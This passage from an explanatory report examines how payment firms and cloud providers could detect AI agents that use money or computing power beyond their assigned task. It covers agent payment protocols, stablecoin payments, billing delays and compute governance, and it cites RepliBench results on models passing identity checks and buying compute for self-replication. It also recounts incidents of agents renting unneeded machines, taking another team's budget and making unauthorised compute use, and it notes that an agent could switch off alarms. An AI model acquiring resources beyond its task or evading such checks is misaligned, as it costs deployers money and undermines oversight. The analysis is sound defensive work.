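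Visa is running a pilot with the financial software firms BILL and Billtrust in which agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. When an agent starts a payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent through a Visa protocol for recognising agents, and BILL then completes the payment. This check establishes that the agent is genuine and recognised, but an agent that had also opened unnecessary cloud accounts would still pass it.

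J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, has tested a stricter check with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money in it. Hyundai Card had set out the agent's powers in a digitally signed mandate. For each request, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate. Kinexys's own AI agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

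The Kinexys check comes much closer to a test for excess use. The deployer sets the limits in a mandate before work starts, a different firm applies them, and the agent can't raise them for itself. But Kinexys can apply the mandate only to requests it receives, so the check would not cover an account that the agent opened elsewhere. Excess use would also go undetected if the mandate were too generous, just as it does when an estimate is padded. The test was a proof of concept, with a single agent on each side.

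The pilots have not yet covered situations where an agent has the most opportunity to acquire things. Daly writes that the pilots are far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate terms and complete purchases independently. An agent paying an approved invoice has little discretion over what it buys.

The commercial purpose of KYA is in some tension with its use for detecting excess. Brodsky wants payment firms to build the checks into their fraud systems so that fewer legitimate purchases fail. If a firm relaxed its other alerts for recognised agents, an agent with a valid identity and a tendency to overspend would attract less attention than it does now. The International Monetary Fund, in a note that Gordon quotes, points out that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, so recognising an agent that has behaved well before is a limited guide to what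 it will do next.

### The customer when software holds the wallet

An AI agent that makes payments usually doesn't become the bank's customer, just as an employee with a company card doesn't. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the legal principal, the party for whom the agent acts, remains a person or an institution even when software makes the payments. Before a software agent can transact in conventional finance, somebody has to open an account, pass KYC and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable if something goes wrong. The bank therefore knows the name of the deployer, who is its customer.

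Cryptocurrency removes that step. A blockchain wallet is essentially a set of secret keys, and whoever holds the keys can move the money. In decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers, software can hold the keys and trade without anyone opening an account. By Gong's principle, the agent is still acting for a person or institution, but no firm has necessarily recorded who it is. An investigator would have to trace the wallet to one of the exchange points that Denton wants to monitor, if the money ever passed through one.

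Even a known deployer may be several steps away from a purchase. Gong describes a chain in which an institution delegates to an agent, which may depend on another company's AI model, an outside data supplier, a wallet operator and further agents. The bank's customer is at the top of this chain, but the decision to buy may come from near the bottom. Gong therefore argues that checking whether the account holder was authorised is no longer enough. Someone must also check whether each economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate. A KYC check at account opening happens too early to establish this.

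### Whether an AI system could pass the checks

A KYC check identifies a responsible person only if an AI system can't pass it under a false name. The best public evidence on this comes from RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. RepliBench measures skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing KYC checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

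The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

The 60% is an average over very different tasks, so it isn't a pass rate for KYC checks. The 11 tasks also cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to them. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later stages. That pattern is more worrying for payment firms and cloud providers than the average is, because their checks are supposed to obstruct the tasks that models did best.

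But the tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and the institute cautions that models that succeed on them might still fail against a real firm. It also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The results cover models released up to October 2025. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

A completed identity check is weaker evidence of a human customer than it used to be. If a firm contacted the supposed owner of an account using independently obtained details, and the owner had never heard of the account, that would reveal far more than an unusual bill. Firms have little reason to check this way while the bills look ordinary and are being paid.

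### A known customer with an unknown aim

Even a perfect identity check would have made little difference in most of the cases so far. Stricter KYC would have confirmed the DN42 deployer's name, but the agent could still have rented the same five machines. When GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget in a simulated workplace, both teams belonged to the same organisation, so a cloud provider's verified customer would have stayed the same. When thieves used the three-person agency's keys, AWS had the correct name for the account but mistook the thieves' purchases for the agency's.

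The difficulty is that the deployer passes the check and the agent does the spending. Suppose a deployer opens an account before anyone knows how its agent will behave. The chance of passing is the same whether the agent later keeps to its task or not:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{agent exceeds its task})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{agent keeps to its task})} = 1.$$

The fact that a customer passed an identity check should not change the estimate of whether the agent is pursuing something other than its assigned task. An attempt to avoid the check is a little more informative. An agent that handles invoices and can already use its company's verified cloud account has no obvious need for a provider that does not ask for a name, although it might innocently choose one because it is cheaper.

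A name is still useful because it gives an investigator someone to question and can help a firm notice that one party holds several accounts. But the only part of a KYC check that deals with aims is the stated purpose, which the deployer usually supplies in general terms and before the agent has bought anything. "Invoice processing" accurately describes a company whether its agent rents one server or fifty, and a firm can distinguish these cases only by looking at what each account later buys.

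## What payment companies can see

Once an account is open, payment companies can track what its holder buys. How much they learn depends on the payment rail, the system that moves the money. This may be a card network, a bank transfer system or the ledger of a stablecoin (a digital coin designed to match the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar).

### The record of a card payment

For the $40 server in the invoice job, the bank that issued the card receives the amount, the time, the merchant's name and country, and a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. The code describes the merchant as a whole, so a small server and a cluster of AI chips from the same cloud provider could easily have the same code. The bank also sees every other purchase the company makes with that card.

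The merchant and its processor typically know more about the buyer, such as the internet address, device type and billing address, because they use these details to catch fraud. The details are less informative when the buyer is an agent, since the internet address may belong to a data centre and the device may be a rented server. Usually only the merchant has a list of what the customer bought. Payment records for some business cards can include itemised data, but only if the merchant supplies it.

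The card issuer can therefore track an agent's spending well, but it sees only some of the agent's accounts and almost nothing of its computing capacity. A first charge from an unfamiliar cloud provider suggests a new account, but a free account produces no charge. Card records also don't show that the prepaid invoice server sat idle for ten days.

An ordinary card payment carries no reliable sign that an agent made it. An agent that controls a web browser can type a card number into a checkout page just as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online logins, warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions.

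### Payments that carry a mandate

Since 2025, payment and AI companies have published several protocols (shared technical rules) for payments by agents. A protocol could best help detect excess use by including a signed statement, written before the purchase, of what the agent may buy. Payment firms could use this statement as a version of expected use. The protocols differ in whether they include such a statement and in who can read it.

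Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026). A user who won't be present for the purchase first signs an "open" mandate containing limits, such as a maximum price. The user signs on a screen that no language model controls, so the agent can't approve its own limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates.

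AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides this authority between two documents. The Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate, which covers the money, goes to the network, the merchant's processor and the firm that supplies the card credentials. These payment firms see the basket only as a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone holding the basket can compute but nobody can feasibly turn back into the basket.

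In a dispute, the parties can bring the two documents together and use the fingerprint to prove that they belong to the same purchase. The current version of the specification doesn't include an automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate from its fingerprint, though it describes one as valuable. An issuer that wanted to know what an agent was buying would have to ask the merchant or the agent. AP2 separates the documents deliberately, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the items people buy in the sensitive information that the protocol protects.

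Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes the problem as knowing that an agent is doing what the user asked "and nothing more". Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), also sends the payment details to the network and the basket to the merchant. In one example, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. Software can enforce the price and the shop, but a product's name, brand or colour is included only for information. The agent's permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, so it can remain valid long after a nine-hour job ends.

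Visa receives the user's instruction. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* quotes a Visa executive saying that the company verifies the instruction, loads it into its network and sends the transaction on if everything matches. Visa also issues agent-specific tokens, which stand in for the card number, and registers the firms that use them. It could therefore distinguish an agent's purchases from the cardholder's own, even when the agent fills in a merchant's ordinary web form.

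The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a narrower permission. The agent's platform sends the card details to a payment processor, which returns a token for the agent to pass to the merchant. The platform's request includes an "allowance" that limits the payment. In an example from Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance covers one payment of up to $100, to one merchant, for one checkout session, before an expiry date. The processor can read and enforce these limits, but the allowance has no field for the task that the purchase serves, so an agent could make many unnecessary purchases, each with a valid allowance.

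x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, lets software pay for a single web request in stablecoins. When a program asks for paid data, the server replies with a price. The program signs a transfer for that amount and asks again, and a firm called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain. The signature authorises only the transfer. The request itself stays off the blockchain, so, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised transfer of the same coin. Anyone can read the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount, but not what the agent had permission to buy. A deployer could add that by combining x402 with an AP2 mandate, for which Google has published sample code.

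A payment firm can't yet count on receiving a mandate. The survey *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026. It judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, to be the most mature protocol it covered. In one of that protocol's modes, an agent sets money aside and signs a series of vouchers as it uses a service. The vouchers stay off the blockchain, so an outsider would see less detail than with x402.

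### A mandate compared with actual purchases

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* are close to an estimate of expected use. They include a total budget, a maximum for each payment, a list of permitted payees, a maximum number of payments and a range of dates. Suppose the invoice company signs a mandate with a budget of $168, which is its expected use plus the 50% margin. The mandate allows up to six payments of no more than $60 each within one week, and only to the company's cloud provider and model vendor. The agent finishes the invoices on the first day but keeps buying.

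| Attempted payment | Total if approved | Result under the mandate | What the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: $40 to the cloud provider | $40 | Approved | The server |
| Day 1: $36 to the model vendor | $76 | Approved | Half of the model calls |
| Day 1: $36 to the model vendor | $112 | Approved | The other half |
| Day 3: $40 to the cloud provider | $152 | Approved | Nothing |
| Day 4: $40 to the cloud provider | $192 | Refused, over budget | Nothing |
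| Day 5: $10 to a second cloud provider | $162 | Refused, payee not listed | Nothing |

The mandate stops the last two payments but not the second server on day 3. The budget exceeds the cost of the job by $56, and the agent can spend the difference on anything the permitted payees sell. After the day 3 purchase, the ratio of spending to expected use for the whole week is still only 0.90. The purchase counts as excess only in a time window that starts after the last invoice, and the issuer doesn't know that date. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists this kind of "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems.

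A more detailed Checkout Mandate might have caught the purchase of the second server. Mastercard's draft lets the user restrict which items an agent may buy, so the company using the agent could have permitted only one server. The cloud provider, as the merchant, would then have been responsible for refusing the second.

Refused payments may be the most useful evidence. Under AP2, a refusal produces a signed receipt with an error code, so payment firms would hold a dated record of an agent trying to pay a cloud provider that its deployer had not approved. Such a record is easier to interpret than a large bill, though the agent may only have been looking for a cheaper server. But if the agent typed the deployer's ordinary card number into that provider's website, nobody would check the payment against the deployer's AP2 mandate.

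### Denton's case for governing agents through finance

In a September 2025 post, Denton applied to finance an argument that others had made about computing power. Governments can influence the training of AI models through advanced chips because chips are quantifiable, their supply is concentrated in a few firms, their use is detectable, and suppliers can deny them to particular users. Denton argued that financial activity has the same four properties. Controls on payments could therefore restrain agents already in use, which controls on training cannot easily do.

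Every card payment has an amount, a few networks carry a large share of these payments, and the card's issuer can refuse any of them. But detecting a payment is much easier than detecting that an agent made it.

Denton suggested five possible measures:

1. Require the registration of wallets that agents control.
2. Manage more strictly the interfaces (APIs) through which software reaches financial services.
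3. Restrict what these wallets may pay for, or cap the number or value of their payments.
4. Flag unusual transactions by agents and pass them on for review.
5. Prepare powers in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

Companies have built voluntary versions of some of these measures. Visa's scheme includes a registry of agents, and AP2's limits on budgets and payees do much of what the third measure proposes, although the user sets them rather than a regulator. The fourth measure comes closest to detecting excess use, but it depends on the first, because a bank can't flag unusual behaviour by agents without knowing which accounts they use. Registration would miss an agent that spends from its deployer's ordinary card, because the agent has no wallet of its own.

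That gap also affects Denton's broader plan, a two-tier financial system in which regulators restrict what agents do with money while people keep their present freedom. To put a payment in the right tier, a bank has to know whether a person or an agent made it. Denton would probably answer that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Money-laundering controls also miss a lot, and Denton thinks the network only needs to be centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult. Regulators could also relax the restrictions if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated.

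Denton's strongest claim is that withdrawing AI systems' financial access could work as a "kill switch", because they cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy without it. This is doubtful for agents that obtain computing power without paying for it. The thieves who ran AI models on keys stolen from the three-person agency did not need a payment account of their own.

### Agents that pay in stablecoins

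Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around these controls. Denton responded to this objection by pointing to the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money. Denton also said that decentralised networks tend to concentrate too, so exchanges and stablecoin issuers would become control points.

The evidence so far suggests that x402 payments depend heavily on a few companies. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs examined x402 payments on three blockchains from May 2025. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, reports that 99.6% of the value was in a single stablecoin, USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze coins at particular addresses. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied 280 days of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs, and found that one facilitator handled 64% of them. They also traced three wallets that paid themselves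 about 27 million times. The first money in those wallets came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so an investigator could have asked those exchanges for the account holders' names.

Exchanges see less of what happens between conversions. If an agent earns stablecoins and buys from sellers who accept them, it may not need ordinary money for a long time. A seller of computing power would eventually convert its income to pay for electricity, but the exchange would have the seller's name, not the agent's.

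The sums are small, and much smaller than the headline figures. OpenZeppelin cited $24 million in x402 payments over 30 days in mid-2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million payments on Base alone in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different blockchains, which might explain part of the gap.

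Many x402 payments aren't purchases in any normal sense. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million on Base, worth $44.1 million, and checked whether the money reached someone outside the payer's control. In 21% of the payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets linked by a common source of funds or a similar trace, though some of these could reflect real customers of a company that holds wallets on their behalf. The value of independent purchases is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 100. It is at least $187,861, the amount that went to services listed in the protocol's main catalogue with no sign of a link to the payer, and at most $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably fictitious.

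Facilitators pay the transaction fees, which makes activity cheap to fake. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

To estimate how much of the $52.7 million in TRM's data came from agents, Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half, or $25.62 million. Hodge then applied a strict and a loose test for agents, which put their share of the remainder at 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Both tests assume that an agent pays varying prices, so they would miss one that buys the same service repeatedly, as the invoice agent does. Hodge estimates that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. The DN42 agent's original cloud bill of $6,531.30 falls within that range, so a single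 runaway agent paying through x402 could double a month's total.

Buyers' spending has changed quickly. Hodge found that in late 2025 most of the money went on speculation, much of it apparently the creation of joke cryptocurrencies. There was also a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. Buyers returned to AI and agent services in the middle of the year, but they paid through a payment router, an intermediary that can hide which service an agent is using.

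Stablecoins could still become a common way for agents to buy computing power in small amounts, because card fees are too high for very small payments. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents per transaction. If the invoice agent paid by card for each of its 9,000 model calls, at 0.8 cents a call, the fees would be about $2,700 on $72 of calls. Paying through x402 would create 9,000 public entries, each with a time and a recipient. Anyone who knew the wallet and the size of the job could see from these entries that the calls continued after the last invoice. A card issuer would see only two $36 charges, which wouldn't show when the calls were made.

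The entries are hard to interpret without that knowledge. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an agent leave identical records, and that these payments fall below nearly every limit on payment size but exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. At its pace of 1,000 calls an hour, the invoice agent would spend about $70,000 in a year, with each payment under one cent.

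## What cloud providers and compute vendors can see, and how soon

Payment firms can see how much an agent spends, while cloud providers and model vendors can see what it buys. Some of the cloud providers' and model vendors' records exist within minutes of an agent's request, up to a day before the cost appears in the billing data.

### Records that don't require reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers already collect, based on privacy policies, public data and conversations with large and small providers. The table applies its categories to the invoice agent and its $40 server.

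| Type of record | In the invoice job | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Company name, card, internet address, login times | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours rented | Hardly or not at all |
| Data-centre measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Sometimes, probably by running less efficiently |
| Measurements inside a machine | How busy the processors and memory are | Sometimes, probably by running less efficiently |
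| Contents | The invoices and the agent's program | Providers don't normally look |

Billing data is hard to falsify because an agent can't use a rented machine unless the provider starts it. Starting it creates a provisioning event, a log entry showing that someone requested or started a machine, account or service. AWS keeps these entries in a log called CloudTrail, and its *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* list what each one contains: who made the request, the service and action they asked for, the settings they chose, and AWS's response. An entry identifies the requester by login or access key, so it can't distinguish an agent from its deployer unless the deployer gave the agent its own login.

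Providers also set quotas, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* defines as the maximum resources or operations for an account. The DN42 agent's five machines had 240 processors in total, and a quota of 40 would have blocked even the first machine, which had 48. An agent that reaches a quota can ask the provider to raise it. That request may be the earliest record of a plan to grow, because the agent makes it before using the extra resources. If an agent with 9,000 invoices to read asked for 200 more processors, the provider would have a good reason to contact the deployer. However, growing companies make the same requests, and an agent could avoid asking by opening a second account with its own quotas.

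Vendors of hosted models can count calls and record when they arrive. Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several companies, now shows which model a customer called and what each session cost. It can attribute that cost to an application, agent or user, according to the technology news site TechTarget. If the invoice company had given its agent a separate identity, it could tell the agent's calls from its staff's. Quotas apply here too. In May 2026, AWS extended the tool that displays them to another group of model calls (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas*, 2026).

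Network traffic can expose a large overrun even when the number of machines looks reasonable. The DN42 scan would have sent about 216 terabytes in a day at its planned 20 gigabits per second, compared with about one terabyte at the limit of 100 megabits per second that the deployer later promised. Firewall alerts about network traffic led staff at the Chinese company Alibaba to an agent's unauthorised use of computing power.

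Heim and colleagues also separate the computing power a customer could have used from the amount it did use. A provider can calculate the first, which is an upper limit, from billing data. The second requires measurements such as processor activity or power draw, which rises considerably when a machine is working, though not in proportion to the work. For example, the invoice agent that left its server on for ten extra days held 249 machine-hours and used about nine, or 3.6%. That figure could result from neglect or from deliberately keeping the server in reserve, but it rules out the machine being busy with some other large job.

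### Minutes for a machine, a day for its cost

AWS had a record of the DN42 agent's machines long before the deployer saw the card charge. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes between a request and its log entry, but does not guarantee it. The FAQs give a typical delay of up to 15 minutes.

Cost data arrives more slowly. The delay between using a cloud service and seeing its cost in billing data, called billing lag, is up to 24 hours for AWS, according to InfoQ. AWS refreshes its billing data at least once a day, and AWS Budgets, its tool for spending alarms, relies on that data. AWS Budgets updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns customers that their costs may pass an alarm's threshold before the alarm reaches them.

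Suppose an agent runs up the DN42 bill of $6,531 over 24 hours, at a steady $272 an hour. A rule against large machines on the account would block the first request, and the deployer would lose nothing. The table shows what happens without such a rule, for three ways the deployer could find out about the spending.

| Time since first machine | Spent so far | Alert on machine requests | $100 budget alarm | Card issuer |
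|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 minutes | $23 to $68 | Reaches the deployer | No alert | No charge yet |
| 1 hour | $272 | Deployer has had at least 45 minutes to act | No alert, though spending passed $100 after 22 minutes | No charge yet |
| 8 hours | $2,177 | New alert for each new machine | May have updated, perhaps without these costs | No charge yet |
| 12 hours | $3,266 | New alert for each new machine | Has probably updated, perhaps still without these costs | No charge yet |
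| 24 hours | $6,531 | New alert for each new machine | Costs have reached the billing data, so an alert follows at this update or the next | Charge appears at about this time |

An early alert saves money only if someone acts on it. If it arrives at midnight and the deployer reads it at eight, the agent has spent $2,177 by then. A budget alarm can trigger an automatic response, such as blocking new resources on the account. At hour 24, that would stop the agent from starting a sixth machine but leave the first five running.

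The deployer doesn't have to wait for the bill to estimate the cost. Provisioning events show which machines started and when, and the provider publishes its prices, so a running estimate is

$$\hat{C}(t) = \sum_k p_k\,h_k(t),$$

where $p_k$ is the hourly price of machine type $k$ and $h_k(t)$ is the number of machine-hours of that type up to time $t$. This leaves out discounts and charges that depend on use, such as those for outgoing data. In the DN42 case, it would have had to include the duplicate services as well as the five planned machines. InfoQ recommends alerts on template requests as well as on machine starts, which would have produced a warning each time the agent reapplied its template.

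AWS can also flag requests that differ significantly from an account's usual pattern. This should work better for a company's established account than for one an agent has just opened, because a new account has no usual pattern.

Billing lag is partly a design choice. The data storage company Snowflake lets customers update their budgets every hour, but more frequent updates use more computing power and so cost more (Snowflake, *Cost management*, 2025). AWS would face the same trade-off on a much larger scale.

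Calls to hosted models need their own alerts because alerts on new machines don't catch them. The thieves who took the three-person agency's keys spent $14,000 in a day, or about $583 an hour. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had stopped requiring customers to enable each model before using it. The agency's chatbot was designed to use one small, cheap model, so restricting the keys to that model would have blocked calls to the expensive ones. Even without that restriction, an alert on the first call to an expensive model would have arrived long before the bill.

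AWS has since added controls for this kind of spending. In August 2026, it extended its automatic detection of unusual costs to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude (AWS, 2026). Kelly's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that on 1 December AWS announced dollar limits for each user or group, with an option to block further spending at the limit. Customers could already build a similar cutoff themselves, and *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, an article on the AWS community site re:Post, explains how. The new limits apply to hosted models, so they wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from renting machines. A limit on the whole account would have stopped it, and AWS may now have one. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an unchecked automated summary of AWS's terms, mentions suspending accounts that exceed a spending limit.

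Most of these alarms belong to the deployer, and an agent with full access to the account, like the one in the DN42 case, might be able to switch them off. InfoQ advises running each agent in a separate account under the company's main one. The company can then use the main account, where the agent has no login, to forbid large machines in the agent's account.

### Inferring what the machines are doing

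A provider may know that an account has ten machines running but not what they are for. Workload classification is an attempt to infer their purpose from usage data, without reading the customer's files. Heim and colleagues want to know whether AI chips are being used to design, train, refine or run a model, or for something else, such as graphics or scientific computing.

A cloud provider can roughly infer what a customer is doing from the order alone. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them was probably training a large model. The provider can make a more precise inference using measurements from the machines. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, produce recognisable patterns of traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet. A provider can write rules to detect these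 features or train a classifier on examples.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers trained them on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Some classifiers for other kinds of high-performance computing did about as well using only power draw. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If the error rate were the same for every kind of job, a provider checking 100,000 ordinary jobs would misclassify 5,000 of them.

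A customer could also disguise its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

Small jobs are harder to identify. A job on one machine produces no traffic between machines, so one of the main clues is missing. Providers often divide a physical server among several customers, so the server's power draw reflects all their work combined. Many agents also don't need their own AI chips. The DN42 machines were general-purpose computers that sent network traffic, and the invoice agent's server mostly passes pages to a model that runs elsewhere. A classifier for AI workloads would reveal little about either.

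Even if a provider correctly classifies a workload as "running a model", it can't tell from that alone whether an agent is reading invoices or has copied itself onto a second machine. The classification is more useful when it contradicts the stated task. Reading invoices doesn't require training a model, so signs of training on an account meant for that job would justify a call to the deployer even if the bill were small.

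### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues wanted governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks against money laundering. They gave providers four roles. As securers, providers would protect AI models and data from theft. The other three roles bear directly on excess use:

- **Record keeper:** the provider stores information about customers and their use of computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because providers already do it for billing and maintenance.
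- **Verifier:** the provider actively checks who the customer is and whether its use matches what it declared. This is feasible for identity and for the amount of computing, and probably for classifying large jobs. Checking which program or data a customer used isn't currently possible without looking at them.
- **Enforcer:** the provider limits or withdraws access. Providers routinely suspend accounts. Stopping one particular AI model is much harder, because the provider would have to know which machines are running it.

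Verification comes closest to a test for excess use. In one of their examples, a customer says it will train several small models rather than one large one, and the provider checks whether its usage fits. If it doesn't, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank does with a suspicious transaction. The same procedure would work for the invoice company. If it declared 13.5 machine-hours and the provider's records showed 249, the provider would ask why. The provider wouldn't need a classifier or access to the invoices, but it would need a declaration, which cloud providers don't usually request for a $40 server.

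A provider could reduce a customer's computing power or hold back new machines while it investigates, which would do less damage than closing the account. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) makes a similar case for regulating cloud access rather than chip sales alone, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a chip is hard to recall once sold. However, a suspension affects the whole account. If the invoice company kept its website and its agent in the same account, suspending it to stop the agent could also take down the website. This is another reason to give each agent a separate account.

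Providers also have a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues worry about cloud companies that develop AI themselves or have close ties to a developer, since both sides gain from overlooking a violation. The incentive is simpler when an agent overspends, because the provider earns money from every machine the agent didn't need. AWS later reduced the DN42 bill. A provider that often makes such reductions has some reason to prevent overruns, but probably a weaker one than the deployer has.

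### Tools built for large training runs

Researchers designed most of this work to detect or control the training of very large AI models. Heim and colleagues based their proposal on the reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They estimated that reaching the threshold would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days, or roughly 130 million chip-hours. An agent that rented four such chips for a day would use 96 chip-hours, less than a millionth of that amount.

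*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) has a similar focus, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing. Heim and Egan did recommend monitoring use below the threshold, but by collecting totals for each region every six months. They also excluded cloud use that doesn't involve advanced AI chips, which they thought was probably most cloud use.

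Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Seven monitor how customers use computing power or where the chips are. The table gives Ansari's ratings and, in the last column, what each mechanism could add to the evidence about an agent renting a few machines.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Value for a small agent |
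|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now | High: every machine and its hours |
| Workload classification | Deployable now if customers cooperate, near-term if they resist | Low, except when it contradicts the stated task |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | A name to contact |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Low: a few machines barely affect a data centre's total |
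| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research and development | Low: AI chips only, and billing data already gives an upper limit |
| Tracking chips' location | Near-term in software, needs research in hardware | Almost none: the provider knows where its machines are |
| Registers of chips and their owners | Near-term, with analysis of trade data deployable now | Almost none: the provider is the owner |

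Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

Built-in counters would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The wait hardly matters for a small agent, because providers already have the most useful mechanism in the table.

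Ansari also finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run finished models. Heim and colleagues left vendors of ready-made hosted models out of their definition of a compute provider, although they thought their methods might still help there. Their main proposal therefore doesn't cover the vendor that sells the invoice agent its 9,000 calls, even though that vendor's count of the calls is the most direct measure of whether the job has ended.

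Within one provider, usage records cover requests of any size. The provider can see a request for a second server as easily as a request for the ten-thousandth, and can check either against a declared task with the same calculation. A scheme for the largest training runs might involve a few dozen companies, whose explanations staff could read, but a scheme for agents would involve many more customers and would have to handle most declarations automatically.

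### What providers agree not to look at

Cloud providers generally promise not to access customers' programs or data without permission, except when necessary to keep the service running or when required by law. Heim and colleagues consider direct inspection an unacceptable method of oversight and propose relying mainly on information that providers already collect. Heim and Egan argue that controls based on billing records therefore need not reduce customers' privacy.

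That is less convincing for the more detailed measurements. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings from inside a machine could reveal details of a customer's data, and they want providers to explain in their terms of service what data they collect and how they use it. Using existing records for a new purpose can also be a problem. Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, so permission to meter a machine for billing doesn't automatically cover judging whether an agent needed the machine.

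Privacy risks also depend on the size of the customer. Heim and colleagues thought the privacy problem was manageable partly because their scheme concerned a few large companies, and data protection law mainly protects individuals. But hobbyists and sole traders also deploy agents, and a log of when such a person's agent starts machines and calls models may reveal their working hours, clients or plans. A scheme that covered small agents would intrude on many more people, even though it would collect less data on each customer.

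Confidential computing lets a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, runs the customer's program and issues a signed statement of facts such as which program ran. Ansari rates this as needing further research before regulators could rely on it. The version on AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, so it suited small tasks better than large training runs. The invoice company might one day use it to prove that its server ran only the approved program. That proof would mean less if the approved program were the agent itself, because the same program can read an invoice or open another cloud account, depending on the model's output.

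## Setting alerts: what anti-money-laundering monitoring teaches

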